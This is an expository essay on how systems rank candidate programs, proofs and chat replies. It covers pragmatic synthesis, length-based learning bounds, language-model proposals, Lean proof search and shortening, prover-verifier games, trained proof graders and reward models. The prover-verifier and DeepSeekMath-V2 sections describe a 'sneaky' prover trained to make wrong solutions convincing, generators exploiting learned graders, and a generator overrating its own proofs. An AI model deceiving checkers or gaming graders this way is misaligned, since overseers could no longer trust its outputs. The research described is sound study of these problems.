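Under the model, a user picks each string with a probability proportional to its share. A user who wants "0s, then a single 1" picks 01 with probability (1/2)/(5/6), or 60%. A user who wants the most general pattern picks 01 with probability (1/2)/(7/3), or 21%, and would more often choose 00, which no other pattern matches. If both patterns were equally likely beforehand, a system that sees 01 should give the narrower one a probability of 60/(60 + 21), or 74%. The narrower pattern is usually written 0+1{1} and the general one 0+1\*, so a system that preferred short expressions would have picked the wrong one.

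Both divisions have the same numerator, the share for 01, and only the sum differs. The same is true for any other string, so the matching pattern with the smallest sum always ranks first. The table therefore gives a single fixed ranking that produces the same order as reasoning about the user, whichever string arrives. Pu and colleagues prove that such a ranking exists for any finite table of programs and examples in which each example either fits a program or doesn't. It also exists if the user reasons about the system's reasoning, the system reasons about that, and so on to any depth.

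The theorem covers only a single example. In a simpler model, where users draw their examples at random from the strings that their pattern matches, a second example can reverse the order. As Pu and colleagues note, Stephen Muggleton showed in 2023 that a fixed score, the program's size plus the logarithm of its generality, ranks the programs after one example. With two examples, generality counts twice. Suppose a short pattern is eight times as probable beforehand as a longer one but matches four times as many strings. The short pattern is ahead by 2 to 1 after one example but behind by 1 to 2 after two, so no single list can give both orders.

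When there are several examples, Pu and colleagues therefore look for an approximate ranking. They simulate users who choose informative examples, run the slow exact method on those examples, and record how it ranks the programs that fit. They either start from a random list of programs and swap pairs that disagree with the records, or train a small neural network to score programs.

In the user study, eight people each tried to convey four expressions, out of 3,500 possible ones, by giving examples. They succeeded in 30 of 32 attempts (94%) with a system that used the ranking, and in 21 of 32 (66%) with one that treated all fitting programs alike. This is a large difference, though it comes from a small sample.

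Pu and colleagues also replayed the examples that people had given in two earlier studies. In a set of 350 regular expressions, using examples first given to a literal system, the exact method recovered 88% of the targets, the list built by swapping 82%, and the literal system 28%. In a set of 17,976 grid patterns, using examples first given to a pragmatic system, the exact method recovered 92%, the neural ranking 87%, and the literal system 15%. The rankings ran more than 100 times as fast as the exact method, but each did much worse on the other set. The neural ranking recovered 35% of the regular expressions, and the swapped list 50% of the grid patterns. In a replay, people also cannot adjust their next example to the system's latest guess, as they would in real use.

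### How many examples length-first search needs

When the examples are a random sample, a preference for short programs has a mathematical guarantee. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, set out a standard version of it. An unknown program of length L, written in an alphabet Σ with |Σ| symbols, gives every input one of two labels. The learner receives m labelled inputs, drawn independently from some distribution. It applies first-fit to all programs, shortest first. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fraction of new inputs from the same distribution on which this program errs is at most

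[L log|Σ| + log(2L²/δ)] / m

where the logarithms are natural. The proof has four steps.

1. A program with an error rate above ε fits m random examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. There are at most |Σ|^ℓ programs of length ℓ, so the chance that any bad program of this length fits is at most |Σ|^ℓ · e^(−εm).
3. Allow a failure probability of δ/(2ℓ²) for each length ℓ. These add up to less than δ over all lengths. Setting the chance in step 2 equal to δ/(2ℓ²) and solving for ε gives [ℓ log|Σ| + log(2ℓ²/δ)]/m.
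4. The true program fits, so the search stops at length L or earlier. The expression grows with ℓ, so its value at L covers whatever the search returns.

For a program of 20 symbols from an alphabet of 10, with δ = 0.05, the numerator is 46.1 + 9.7 = 55.7. The error is at most 0.28 with 200 examples and 0.056 with 1,000. That is a modest amount of data, but there are 10^20 strings of length 20, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 3,000 years. Doubling the length to 40 symbols raises the bound at 1,000 examples only to 0.10, but it raises the number of strings to 10^40.

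Length enters the proof only through the count in step 2, so another prior can replace it. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Chan and Cotterell (2026) prove a version for any prior. If a program has prior probability p and agrees with the target on all m random examples, its error is at most [log(1/p) + log(1/δ)]/m. With 200 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.25 for a program with prior probability 10^(−20) and 0.08 for one with 10^(−6). A prior that suits the task therefore reduces the data needed as well as the amount of search.

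Neither bound helps FlashFill much, because with one or two examples both are far above 1 for programs of this size, and users don't pick their examples at random. FlashFill instead depends on its ranking matching what people want.

### Language models that propose programs

Singhal and colleagues avoid the enormous search by having a language model suggest candidates. Their method works as follows.

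1. Split 200 labelled examples into 100 for training and 100 for validation.
2. Show the model the training examples and ask for a concise Python function that captures the rule directly and is not itself a trainable model.
3. Repeat this up to five times with the same prompt, without telling the model how earlier proposals did.
4. Discard duplicates and any program that fails to give an answer on some example.
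5. Run the remaining programs on the validation examples and return the one with the fewest errors.

Length plays no part in the selection. It matters only through the word "concise" in the prompt and through the model's own habits.

If each proposal has probability p of being good, finding a good one takes roughly 1/p attempts, whereas blind search would need 10^20. Singhal and colleagues prove a guarantee along these lines, but it is weak with only five proposals. At δ = 0.05, it applies only if p is at least 52%, and even then the error can be 35 percentage points above that of a good proposal. The evidence for the method therefore comes from the test results.

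The tests used 10,000 new inputs per task, mostly strings of 100 bits or digits. Each label applied to half the inputs, so guessing scores 50%. "With tools" means the model could run code while preparing a proposal.

| Question to answer | GPT-5-Thinking with tools | GPT-5-Thinking without tools | Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s even? | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Is it even in the first half? | 100% | 51% | 100% |
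| Is it even among 3 hidden positions? | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Is it even among 10 hidden positions? | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Does 001111111 occur? | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| Does 10101010 occur? | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| Is the string a palindrome? | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Are two kinds of brackets balanced? | 100% | 80% | 81% |
| Is the number of 1s even after one step of a cellular automaton? | 100% | 50% | 53% |
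| Is the number prime? | 100% | 53% | 100% |
| Is the number plus 47 prime? | 81% | 64% | 68% |
| Does a graph have many separate parts? | 97% | 51% | 96% |
| Is the number of 1s in the SHA-256 hash even? | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A short rule can still be improbable under a language model's prior. The SHA-256 task is the clearest failure. A cryptographic hash scrambles its input so thoroughly that the examples give no hint of the rule, yet a few lines of Python compute the label with a standard library, so the length bound still covers this task. If a model had proposed that program, it would have made no validation errors and would almost certainly have been selected, so the task failed because no model proposed it. Adding 47 before testing for primality makes the rule only slightly longer, but accuracy fell from 100% to 81%. Five rewordings of the prompt gave between 78% and 87%.

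The large effect of tools makes it harder to treat the model as simply a prior. For the ten hidden positions, GPT-5-Thinking found the rule by solving a system of linear equations built from the examples. Much of the search happened before the program reached validation.

Writing a program still made a difference. GPT-5-Thinking scored 79% on the ten hidden positions and 59% on the brackets when it had the same tools and labelled examples but had to label new inputs directly. Small language models trained or fine-tuned on the 200 examples scored between 49% and 54% on all four even-or-odd tasks. Even a small network trained on 100,000 examples for the ten hidden positions fitted nearly all of them but labelled only 51% of new inputs correctly.

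Singhal and colleagues also prove that training by gradient descent with b bits of precision needs at least on the order of √N/2^b examples for this task, where N is the number of possible rules. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten positions out of 100, so √N is about 4 million. But at 16 bits the limit is only about 60 examples, up to a constant factor, so the experiments are much stronger evidence than the theorem.

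The length bound doesn't explain the successes at 200 examples either. Singhal and colleagues calculated it with δ = 10^(−10) for compact programs that solve three of the tasks, and it guarantees nothing at 200 examples. At 1,000 examples, it guarantees 47% accuracy for the ten hidden positions if length is measured in characters and 77% if measured in Python tokens.

Fitting the examples also did not guarantee correct predictions on new inputs. With ten examples, the method's programs for three of the tasks fitted the training data perfectly but scored about 50% on new inputs. With 100 examples, it solved the ten hidden positions and primality but still scored 50% on the cellular automaton.

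### Ranking texts and ranking behaviours

A language model assigns probabilities to program texts, but users usually care about what a program does. Suppose a model proposes four Python expressions for turning "Bill Gates" into "Gates". It assigns 30% to the constant `"Gates"`, 20% each to `text.split()[-1]`, `text.split(" ")[-1]` and `text[text.rfind(" ")+1:]`, and the remaining 10% to other texts. The constant is the most probable text, but the other three expressions all return the last word of an ordinary name, so returning the last word is the most probable behaviour, at 60%.

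Chan and Cotterell rank behaviours this way, adding up the probabilities of all the texts that behave alike. (The Solomonoff prior also adds up the programs that produce the same output.) No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs always agree, so the method runs each program on 64 sample inputs and groups those whose outputs all match. The groups depend on the sample. If one input is a name with a trailing space, text.split()[-1] still returns the surname, while the other two last-word expressions return an empty string. When the experiments used very few sample inputs, the method often chose a group whose programs failed later tests. With more inputs, it chose the right group less often, but when it did, the program it returned was more reliable.

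Ranking programs by the probability a model gives their text also tends to favor shorter ones. That probability is the product of the token probabilities, so every extra token lowers it. A 10-token program with each token at 80% has a probability of 11%, while a 20-token program with each token at 85% has a probability of 4%. In *From Words to Code*, Khatry, Deep and colleagues (2023) rank programs by the average log-probability per token, which removes this penalty and would put the 20-token program first.

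Their system also compares programs by behaviour, but for a different purpose. It shows the user up to three programs, so it moves a program down the list if a higher one already gives the same output, which leaves room for programs that behave differently. In one example, a user asked for code to trim the last character from every entry in a column. The correct program was tenth among the model's 25 proposals. Sorting by average log-probability moved it to fifth, removing programs that crashed moved it to fourth, and demoting programs with duplicate output moved it to third, where the user would see it. Finally, the system had the model predict the output table directly and favoured programs whose output matched, which put the correct program first. Pooling probabilities suits a system that returns only one program, because different programs with the same behaviour then count in favour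 of that behaviour.

Chan and Cotterell's system can also ask the user questions. It samples 64 programs, picks the test input whose output would give it the most information about which group is right, and asks the user for that output. It drops the programs that disagree with the answer and samples new ones if too few remain. Once one group has more than half of the remaining probability, it returns a program from that group.

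If the probabilities are exact, an answer removes some groups without changing the order of the remaining groups. The group with more than half of the probability is then the highest-ranked behaviour that fits all the answers, so the method amounts to first-fit over behaviours. It returns a wrong program exactly when some behaviour ranked above the true one also fits every answer. Good questions make this less likely, but they can't correct the ranking.

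Chan and Cotterell tested this method on CodeARC, a benchmark of 1,114 Python functions with the names removed, using six language models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Starting from one example, the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, found a correct program for 33% of the functions with the new method and 25% when it chose its own questions and decided when to stop. The figure was 22% without any questions, when the system sampled 112 programs and returned one from the largest group that fitted the example. The new method beat the model's own choice of questions for five of the six models, but did worse with Ministral-8B, at 17% against 24%.

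Depending on the model, between 13% and 49% of runs ended because no sampled program fitted all the answers. In another 34% to 63%, the system settled on a wrong behaviour. For every model, the largest group at the start was correct much less often than its share of the probability implied, so the prior was overconfident as well as often wrong about the order. Chan and Cotterell caution that the benchmark's functions may not be the ones people would find most plausible, so the ranking might suit real users better than these results suggest. The models are also far smaller than the leading ones of 2026. Sampling more programs raised accuracy, which was still rising at 256 samples. This suggests that many of the failures happened because no correct program had been sampled.

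## Short proofs and proofs that are easy to check

A checker can settle whether a formal proof is valid, whereas a program can fit every example a user gives and still be wrong about the next case. But a theorem usually has many valid proofs, so a system still needs an ordering to decide which to look for first and which to keep. A system that prefers simple proofs could rank them by length, by how much computation it takes to check them, or by how easily a person can follow them. These orderings often agree, but a proof can rank near the top of one and near the bottom of another.

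### What Lean checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The user states a theorem and proves it with commands called tactics, which might split a problem into cases or simplify an equation. The tactics build a fully detailed proof, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks each step against fixed logical rules. The kernel accepts a proof if every step follows the rules, however long or unclear the proof is. A faulty tactic can't make a sound kernel accept a false theorem, because the kernel checks whatever proof the tactic produced.

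A problem from the 1964 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) separates the orderings. If a, b and c are the sides of a triangle, prove that

a²(b + c − a) + b²(c + a − b) + c²(a + b − c) ≤ 3abc.

*BFS-Prover* (Xin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) gives a Lean proof that uses only one tactic, nlinarith, with the hint that the squares of a − b, b − c and c − a are never negative. The tactic multiplies known inequalities and searches for a combination that proves the result.

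A person would learn more from the combination itself. Twice the difference between the right side and the left side is

(b + c − a)(b − c)² + (c + a − b)(c − a)² + (a + b − c)(a − b)².

Any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third, so none of these terms is negative. This argument would be longer in Lean than the one-line proof, but Lean would have less to search for, and a reader could see why the inequality holds.

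### Length and the choice of axioms

The "shortest proof" of a theorem is undefined until we fix a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules. For programs, the invariance theorem says that switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant. Kurt Gödel showed in 1936 that proofs have no such limit. His speed-up theorem says that, given a consistent system and a stronger one, for any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem provable in both has a proof of n symbols in the stronger system, while its shortest proof in the weaker one has more than f(n) symbols.

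The standard example is the sentence "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols." Peano arithmetic is the usual set of axioms for whole numbers, and a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros.

1. Suppose it had such a proof. The sentence would then be false, and Peano arithmetic could establish that by going through the short proof line by line. It would prove both the sentence and its negation, so it would be inconsistent.
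2. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then, no such proof exists and the sentence is true.
3. Peano arithmetic can still prove it by brute force, by listing every string of fewer than a googolplex symbols and confirming that none is a proof of the sentence. This proof is finite, but it must have at least a googolplex symbols.
4. Now add the axiom "Peano arithmetic is consistent". Steps 1 and 2 become a short proof.

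A program written in one language can be run in another by putting an interpreter in front of it. Nothing comparable can be put in front of the proof here, because Peano arithmetic can't prove the missing axiom.

Harvey Friedman found less artificial cases. One concerns sequences of trees (branching diagrams with a root) in which the kth tree has at most k + 10 nodes. In any long enough sequence, some tree fits inside a later one. Peano arithmetic can prove that some length is enough, but its shortest proof has at least A(1000) symbols, where A(0) = 1 and each later value is 2 raised to the power of the one before. A(5) has 19,729 digits. The theorem has a short proof in second-order arithmetic, which adds axioms about sets of numbers.

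Lean users are unlikely to run into A(1000), but they routinely encounter a milder version of the effect. They build on Mathlib, a large shared library of theorems. When a proof cites a library theorem, only the citation counts towards its length, so adding one lemma to the library can shorten a long proof enough to move it to the top of the ordering.

### Searching for the most promising proof first

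An ordering can matter before any proof exists, because it determines where a search looks first. A Lean proof grows one tactic at a time, and after each tactic Lean displays the proof state, a list of what remains to prove. Xin and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, use a language model with 7 billion parameters to suggest tactics. Their search is called best-first because it keeps a queue of proof states, sorted by score:

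1. Take the state with the highest score and have the model sample a few tactics for it.
2. Run each tactic in Lean. If one completes the proof, stop.
3. Discard the tactics that cause errors. Each of the others leads to a new state, which joins the queue with its own score.

A state's score depends on the path of tactics that led to it:

score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L^α

Here p₁ is the model's probability for the first tactic on the path, p₂ for the second, and so on. L is the number of tactics, and α is a setting between 0 and 1.

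With α = 0, the score is the logarithm of the whole path's probability, so extra tactics count against a proof just as extra tokens count against a program. Compare a path of two tactics that each have a probability of 50% with a path of ten that each have 80%:

| Path | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 0.5 | Score at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tactics at 50% | −1.39 | −0.98 | −0.69 |
| 10 tactics at 80% | −2.23 | −0.71 | −0.22 |

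The short path ranks first at α = 0, although the model gave each step on it a lower probability than the steps on the long path. The long path ranks first once α passes about 0.3. At α = 1, the score is the average log-probability per tactic, the same correction that Khatry and colleagues apply to the tokens of a program.

The penalty on long proofs is severe at α = 0 because the search expands states roughly from most to least probable. If every tactic has a probability of 50%, a proof of 10 tactics has a probability of 1/1,024, so up to 1,023 other states at each depth could be expanded before it. For a proof of 17 tactics, that number is 131,071. One pass of BFS-Prover expands at most 600 states.

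With length normalisation, a path's average stays high for as long as the model assigns probability close to 1 to pointless tactics, such as swapping two terms and swapping them back. An intermediate α is a compromise between this risk and the bias against long proofs.

Xin and colleagues tested the system on the 244 competition problems in the Lean test set of miniF2F. With α = 0.5 and about 2.5 million model calls per problem, it proved 70.83% of them. Adding proofs from searches at α = 0 and α = 1 raised the total to 72.95%, about five more problems. The extra proofs could come from the different orderings or just from more searching, since no comparison changes α alone. An ordering can decide which proofs a limited search finds, but these results don't show how much length normalisation helped.

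The training makes the matter even less clear. The researchers used expert iteration, in which a system repeatedly searches for proofs and trains on the ones it finds. In each round they first removed the theorems that a simple search could already prove, then added the proofs the system found for harder theorems to the training data. The average proof grew from 10.2 tactics in an earlier round to 16.7 in a later one. They kept α at 0 throughout "to minimize inductive bias", although that setting makes the score penalise length. The longer proofs must therefore have come from better tactic probabilities and harder theorems, not from length normalisation.

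Other provers soon overtook BFS-Prover. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski et al., 2025) describes models such as Seed-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2, which were trained by reinforcement learning. A model produces many outputs, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward depended only on whether Lean accepted the proof. This was enough for near-gold-medal performance at the IMO, but it did not favor shorter proofs.

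### Shortening proofs that already work

Seed-Prover's Lean proof of the first problem of the 2025 IMO is 4,357 lines long and has 16 times as many characters as the informal proof. Gu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to shorten proofs like this. They measure length in Lean tokens, so a long name counts no more than a short one, and they ignore comments and line breaks.

There was no ready supply of long proofs paired with short ones, so they made their own. They broke solutions to competition-style problems into 518,000 small theorems, filtered out the trivial ones, and had Goedel-Prover-V2 prove the rest. That gave 145,000 proofs to practise on. One version of ProofOptimizer learned from them by expert iteration:

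1. For each proof, sample four shorter versions.
2. Run them through Lean and keep the shortest valid one, or the original if nothing beats it.
3. Train the model on the cases where the new proof is at least 20% shorter.
4. Repeat, starting from the shortened proofs.

Another version added reinforcement learning, where the reward was the fraction of the proof removed, or zero if the new proof was invalid. With a single attempt, it shortened miniF2F proofs by 64% on average, compared with 49% for expert iteration. With the best of 32 attempts, expert iteration was slightly ahead, at 72% against 71%. Expert iteration had a larger lead with 32 attempts on PutnamBench, a set of harder university competition problems, at 26% against 21%. Reinforcement learning improved individual attempts but made them more alike, which is a disadvantage when Lean can easily pick out the valid proofs from many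 attempts.

For the main results, the researchers ran the expert-iteration model repeatedly, each time starting from the shortest valid proof so far. They sampled 64 candidates in each of six rounds and 1,024 in each of two more. They sampled many more for the four IMO proofs.

| Source of the long proofs | Proofs | Average length before | Average length after | Average cut per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
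| miniF2F | 194 | 334 | 75 | 87.9% |
| PutnamBench | 75 | 1,468 | 811 | 57.2% |
| IMO 2025 | 4 | 22,665 | 11,737 | 49.9% |

Long proofs shrank by a smaller percentage than short ones. The PutnamBench proofs lost 57% of their length on average, but their total length fell by only 45%. A proof of more than 11,000 tokens is still long even after losing half its length.

Most of the shorter proofs were also faster to check. On miniF2F, 114 of the 194 sped up by more than 10%, and 56 by more than 50%. On PutnamBench, 50 of the 75 sped up by more than 10%, and 22 by more than 50%. But some proofs became much slower, usually because the model had replaced an efficient argument with a command to try every case, which takes very few tokens even when there are a million cases.

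Gu and colleagues then ranked the candidates by Lean's "heartbeats", a count that approximates computing time, instead of by length. The short but slow proofs disappeared. Of the miniF2F proofs, 138 sped up by more than 10% and 81 by more than 50%, while the proofs were only slightly longer than before. Length is therefore a fair guide to checking time, but it is better to measure checking time directly when that is the goal.

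Gu and colleagues give human understanding as one reason to shorten proofs, but they measure length, checking time and usefulness as training data, not whether the proofs became clearer. Removing a tactic that does nothing surely helps a reader, but replacing an explicit argument with one powerful tactic may make the proof harder to understand, as in the triangle inequality.

All these theorems already had proofs, so here the preference mainly changed how the proofs were written, and sometimes which argument they used. It can also indirectly affect what a system proves later. When the researchers trained the same base model on either the original or the shortened proofs of the same theorems, the model trained on the shortened proofs scored about 2% better on miniF2F, though they call this experiment preliminary.

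### Solutions that a weaker model can check

A proof doesn't have to be clear to pass Lean, and Lean can't check an argument in ordinary English. A weaker language model can try to, and arguments it can follow might also be easier for people to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this at OpenAI on grade-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. The models were much weaker and the problems much easier than those of 2026, but the study measured whether people could check the solutions, which is still uncommon in this area.

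The work began with a model trained by reinforcement learning only to reach correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each question in several ways, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

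The remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a verifier trained with about a thousandth as much compute. The prover should convince the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with wrong ones in its sneaky role. The ideal outcome is complete, meaning that the helpful solutions are always correct and the verifier accepts them. It is also sound, meaning that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write.

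Each round has two phases:

1. Train a fresh verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using problems with known answers. The solutions come from the original prover and from the helpful and sneaky provers of earlier rounds.
2. Train a fresh prover against this verifier, assigning it one of the roles at random for each problem.

The next verifier is thus trained on the sneaky prover's most convincing wrong solutions. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. In the third, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic was then consistent throughout, so a reader had to go back to the question to find the mistake.

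In the helpful role, the prover's reward depends on correctness only when the verifier scores a solution as more convincing than average. Suppose the prover writes four solutions to a problem, and the verifier scores them 4, 2, 0 and −2. Subtracting the average of 1 leaves 3, 1, −1 and −3. A solution with an above-average score earns its adjusted score if it is correct and loses the same amount if it is wrong, so the most convincing solution earns 3 or −3. Both solutions with below-average scores get −1, whether they are right or wrong.

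A correct solution that the verifier finds unconvincing earns no more than a wrong one. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers developed recognisably different styles, so the verifier could learn to tell them apart without learning to find mistakes.

In the main human study, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements, again with 45 seconds for each. Correct and incorrect solutions were balanced, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. As the rounds went on, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they did as well on these as on solutions from the model before training, and the prover had become much more accurate.

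A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute was too weak for stable training. One as large as the prover did not become more robust over the training rounds, and the prover's solutions were hard for people to check. The preference for checkable solutions therefore depends on choosing a suitably limited verifier, and the right size for grade-school maths may be wrong for harder problems. The human evidence is also narrow, since spotting an error in 45 seconds is only one kind of understanding. The finding that sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge comes from a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws.

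This preference did change which problems the model solved. The method achieved only half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracies as about 60% with the method and 80% with training for correctness alone.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to solve the problem and another to explain the solution. Kim and Lee tried this by training a solver only for correct answers, freezing it, and then training a translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, and it loses reward if it makes a wrong answer convincing. A sneaky translator again supplies misleading examples.

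On a test set of 1,024 grade-school problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translated solutions 56.9%. The prover in a version of the ordinary game got 22.3%. That gap probably exaggerates the benefit because this prover couldn't reason before writing its solution, as Kim and Lee point out. The translated solutions became shorter and more structured, but without a human study we don't know whether people would find them easier to check. Because the solver has already chosen the answer, the preference for checkable text affects almost only how the solution is written.

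### Training against a proof grader

Checking a model's final answer against a known one is little help when the task is to prove something, because the model can reach the right answer by a faulty argument, and many theorems have no numerical answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead train a language model to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose and use the grades as a reward.

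The verifier scores a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Experts graded a sample of proofs for the initial training. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's.

The verifier could still give a bad proof the right score while citing errors that didn't exist. The researchers therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the alleged errors exist and justify the score. After they included its judgement in the verifier's reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same.

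The generator, which writes the proofs, must also grade its own work. When the researchers had earlier asked it to do both, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Provided that the output follows the required format, the new reward is

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score) × (quality of the self-analysis).

The verifier supplies the first score and the judgement of the self-analysis. If the self-analysis is otherwise perfect, the reward works out as follows:

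| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The scoring always rewards the generator for grading its own proof honestly, but it rewards a better proof more, so the generator gains most by finding and fixing its errors before it finishes. The scoring also favours detailed proofs, because a correct proof that skips details gets only half marks. A terse proof that an expert would accept can therefore rank below a long one that spells out every step, which is the reverse of ProofOptimizer's ordering.

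As the generator improves, its errors become harder to find, so the verifier needs new training data too. A generator can also learn to exploit a fixed learned score. Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier decide by majority vote which complaints were valid. If enough valid complaints supported the lowest score, the proof got that score, and if no complaint was valid, it got a 1. In the last two training rounds, this procedure replaced human grading entirely.

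For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 starts with 64 proofs and grades each 64 times. It then takes the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and revises each using eight of the analyses from its grading, preferring those that report errors. It stops when a proof passes all 64 gradings or after 16 rounds. With this method, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded the final proofs.

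The ordering affects which proofs the system finds, since the scores determine both what is rewarded in training and which drafts are kept. The competition results come from combining training with a very large search, and they don't show how much each contributed. Passing 64 gradings is weaker evidence than passing 64 independent checks, because the same model writes the proofs and does all the grading, so an error it tends to miss could pass every time. Lean's kernel avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the model's judgment, but it needs a formal proof.

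### Certified proofs that people have yet to understand

In autumn 2026, AI systems began to settle major research problems with proofs that Lean had checked. Mathematicians could then know that a result was true well before they knew why.

One example is the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, which describes how the number of arithmetic steps grows with matrix size. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices, and Volker Strassen showed in the late 1960s that n^2.81 is enough. In November 2026, OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues had often been extremely confident that ω was 2. Many experts' informal ordering had put the wrong answer first, and a certificate is especially useful when a result contradicts what experts expect.

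A certificate establishes only the formal statement that was proved. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) checked both the formal proof and whether its statements matched the accompanying paper. The auditors rebuilt all 592 modules of the proof and ran its 95,910 declarations through two separate checking programs, which guards against a bug in either one. They then compared the formal statements with the paper, part of which concerns how much computation it takes to decide whether all the items in a list are different. OpenAI's Lean version proves a bound for a kind of tensor network but does not cover general Boolean circuits, the standard model of a computer's logic gates. Neither checking program could have detected this gap, because the formal proof contained no error. The auditors then wrote a Lean proof of the link between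 the tensor networks and Boolean circuits.

Specialists already rely on certificates in their own fields. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved a result in quantum parallel repetition, which concerns how fast the chance of winning falls when players must win many copies of a game at once. A stronger version, one of his favourite problems, stayed open. When OpenAI produced a proof, Yuen was at first too busy to look at the write-up. He wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he presumed the proof was correct, citing a reported Lean formalisation.

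The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is the clearest case, because the people involved have described both sides of it. It concerns polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. A variable's influence is the squared change in the value when that variable flips, averaged over all inputs. In 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes the value by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. The conjecture is that some variable always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the polynomial's variance and d its degree, however many variables there are. If it is true, then on most random inputs quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads of the data than ordinary computers need.

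In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the startup Physical Superintelligence reports that a research system running a non-public Anthropic model had a complete proof of the conjecture on the third day and that Lean accepted it. The system later improved the result twice, and Lean accepted the final version too.

Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that he had not yet understood the proof of his own conjecture. He believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because other experts had gone over and understood it. The certificate rules out the kind of mistake that invalidated an attempted proof he had blogged about in 2019. Either reason might have been enough for belief, but the experts could also explain which ideas made the proof work and where else those ideas might apply.

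That explanation took separate work. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) reorganised the proof around four main steps and related each to earlier mathematics, with some help from Anthropic's public models. To bring out the main ideas, they did not try to get the best constants, so their version guarantees less influence than the original. A stronger bound counted as an improvement in PSI's search, but Blanc and colleagues put a proof of a weaker bound first because it was easier for readers to follow.

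## Ranking chat replies with a reward model

No program can certify a reply to "How should I tell my manager that I'm leaving?" the way Lean can certify a proof. Many replies would be acceptable, and people disagree about which are better. Developers therefore learn the ordering from comparisons. They show raters two replies to the same prompt, record which one each rater prefers, and train a reward model to give the preferred reply the higher score.

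### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose every reply to a prompt has a positive strength s, and reply A beats reply B with probability s_A/(s_A + s_B). A reply of strength 3 then beats a reply of strength 1 three times out of four. Now define a reply's score r as the natural logarithm of its strength, so that s = e^r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) gives

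P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference, written σ(r_A − r_B). A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 3 gives 95%. The formula is a substantive assumption about raters because it implies that if A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, then A beats C by 6 to 1. It also can't represent a group of raters who mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

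For one comparison, the training loss is −ln σ(d), where d is the score of the chosen reply minus the score of the rejected one. The slope of this loss pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down by the same amount, σ(−d):

| Score difference d | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (wrong order) | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 (right order) | 0.13 | 0.12 |

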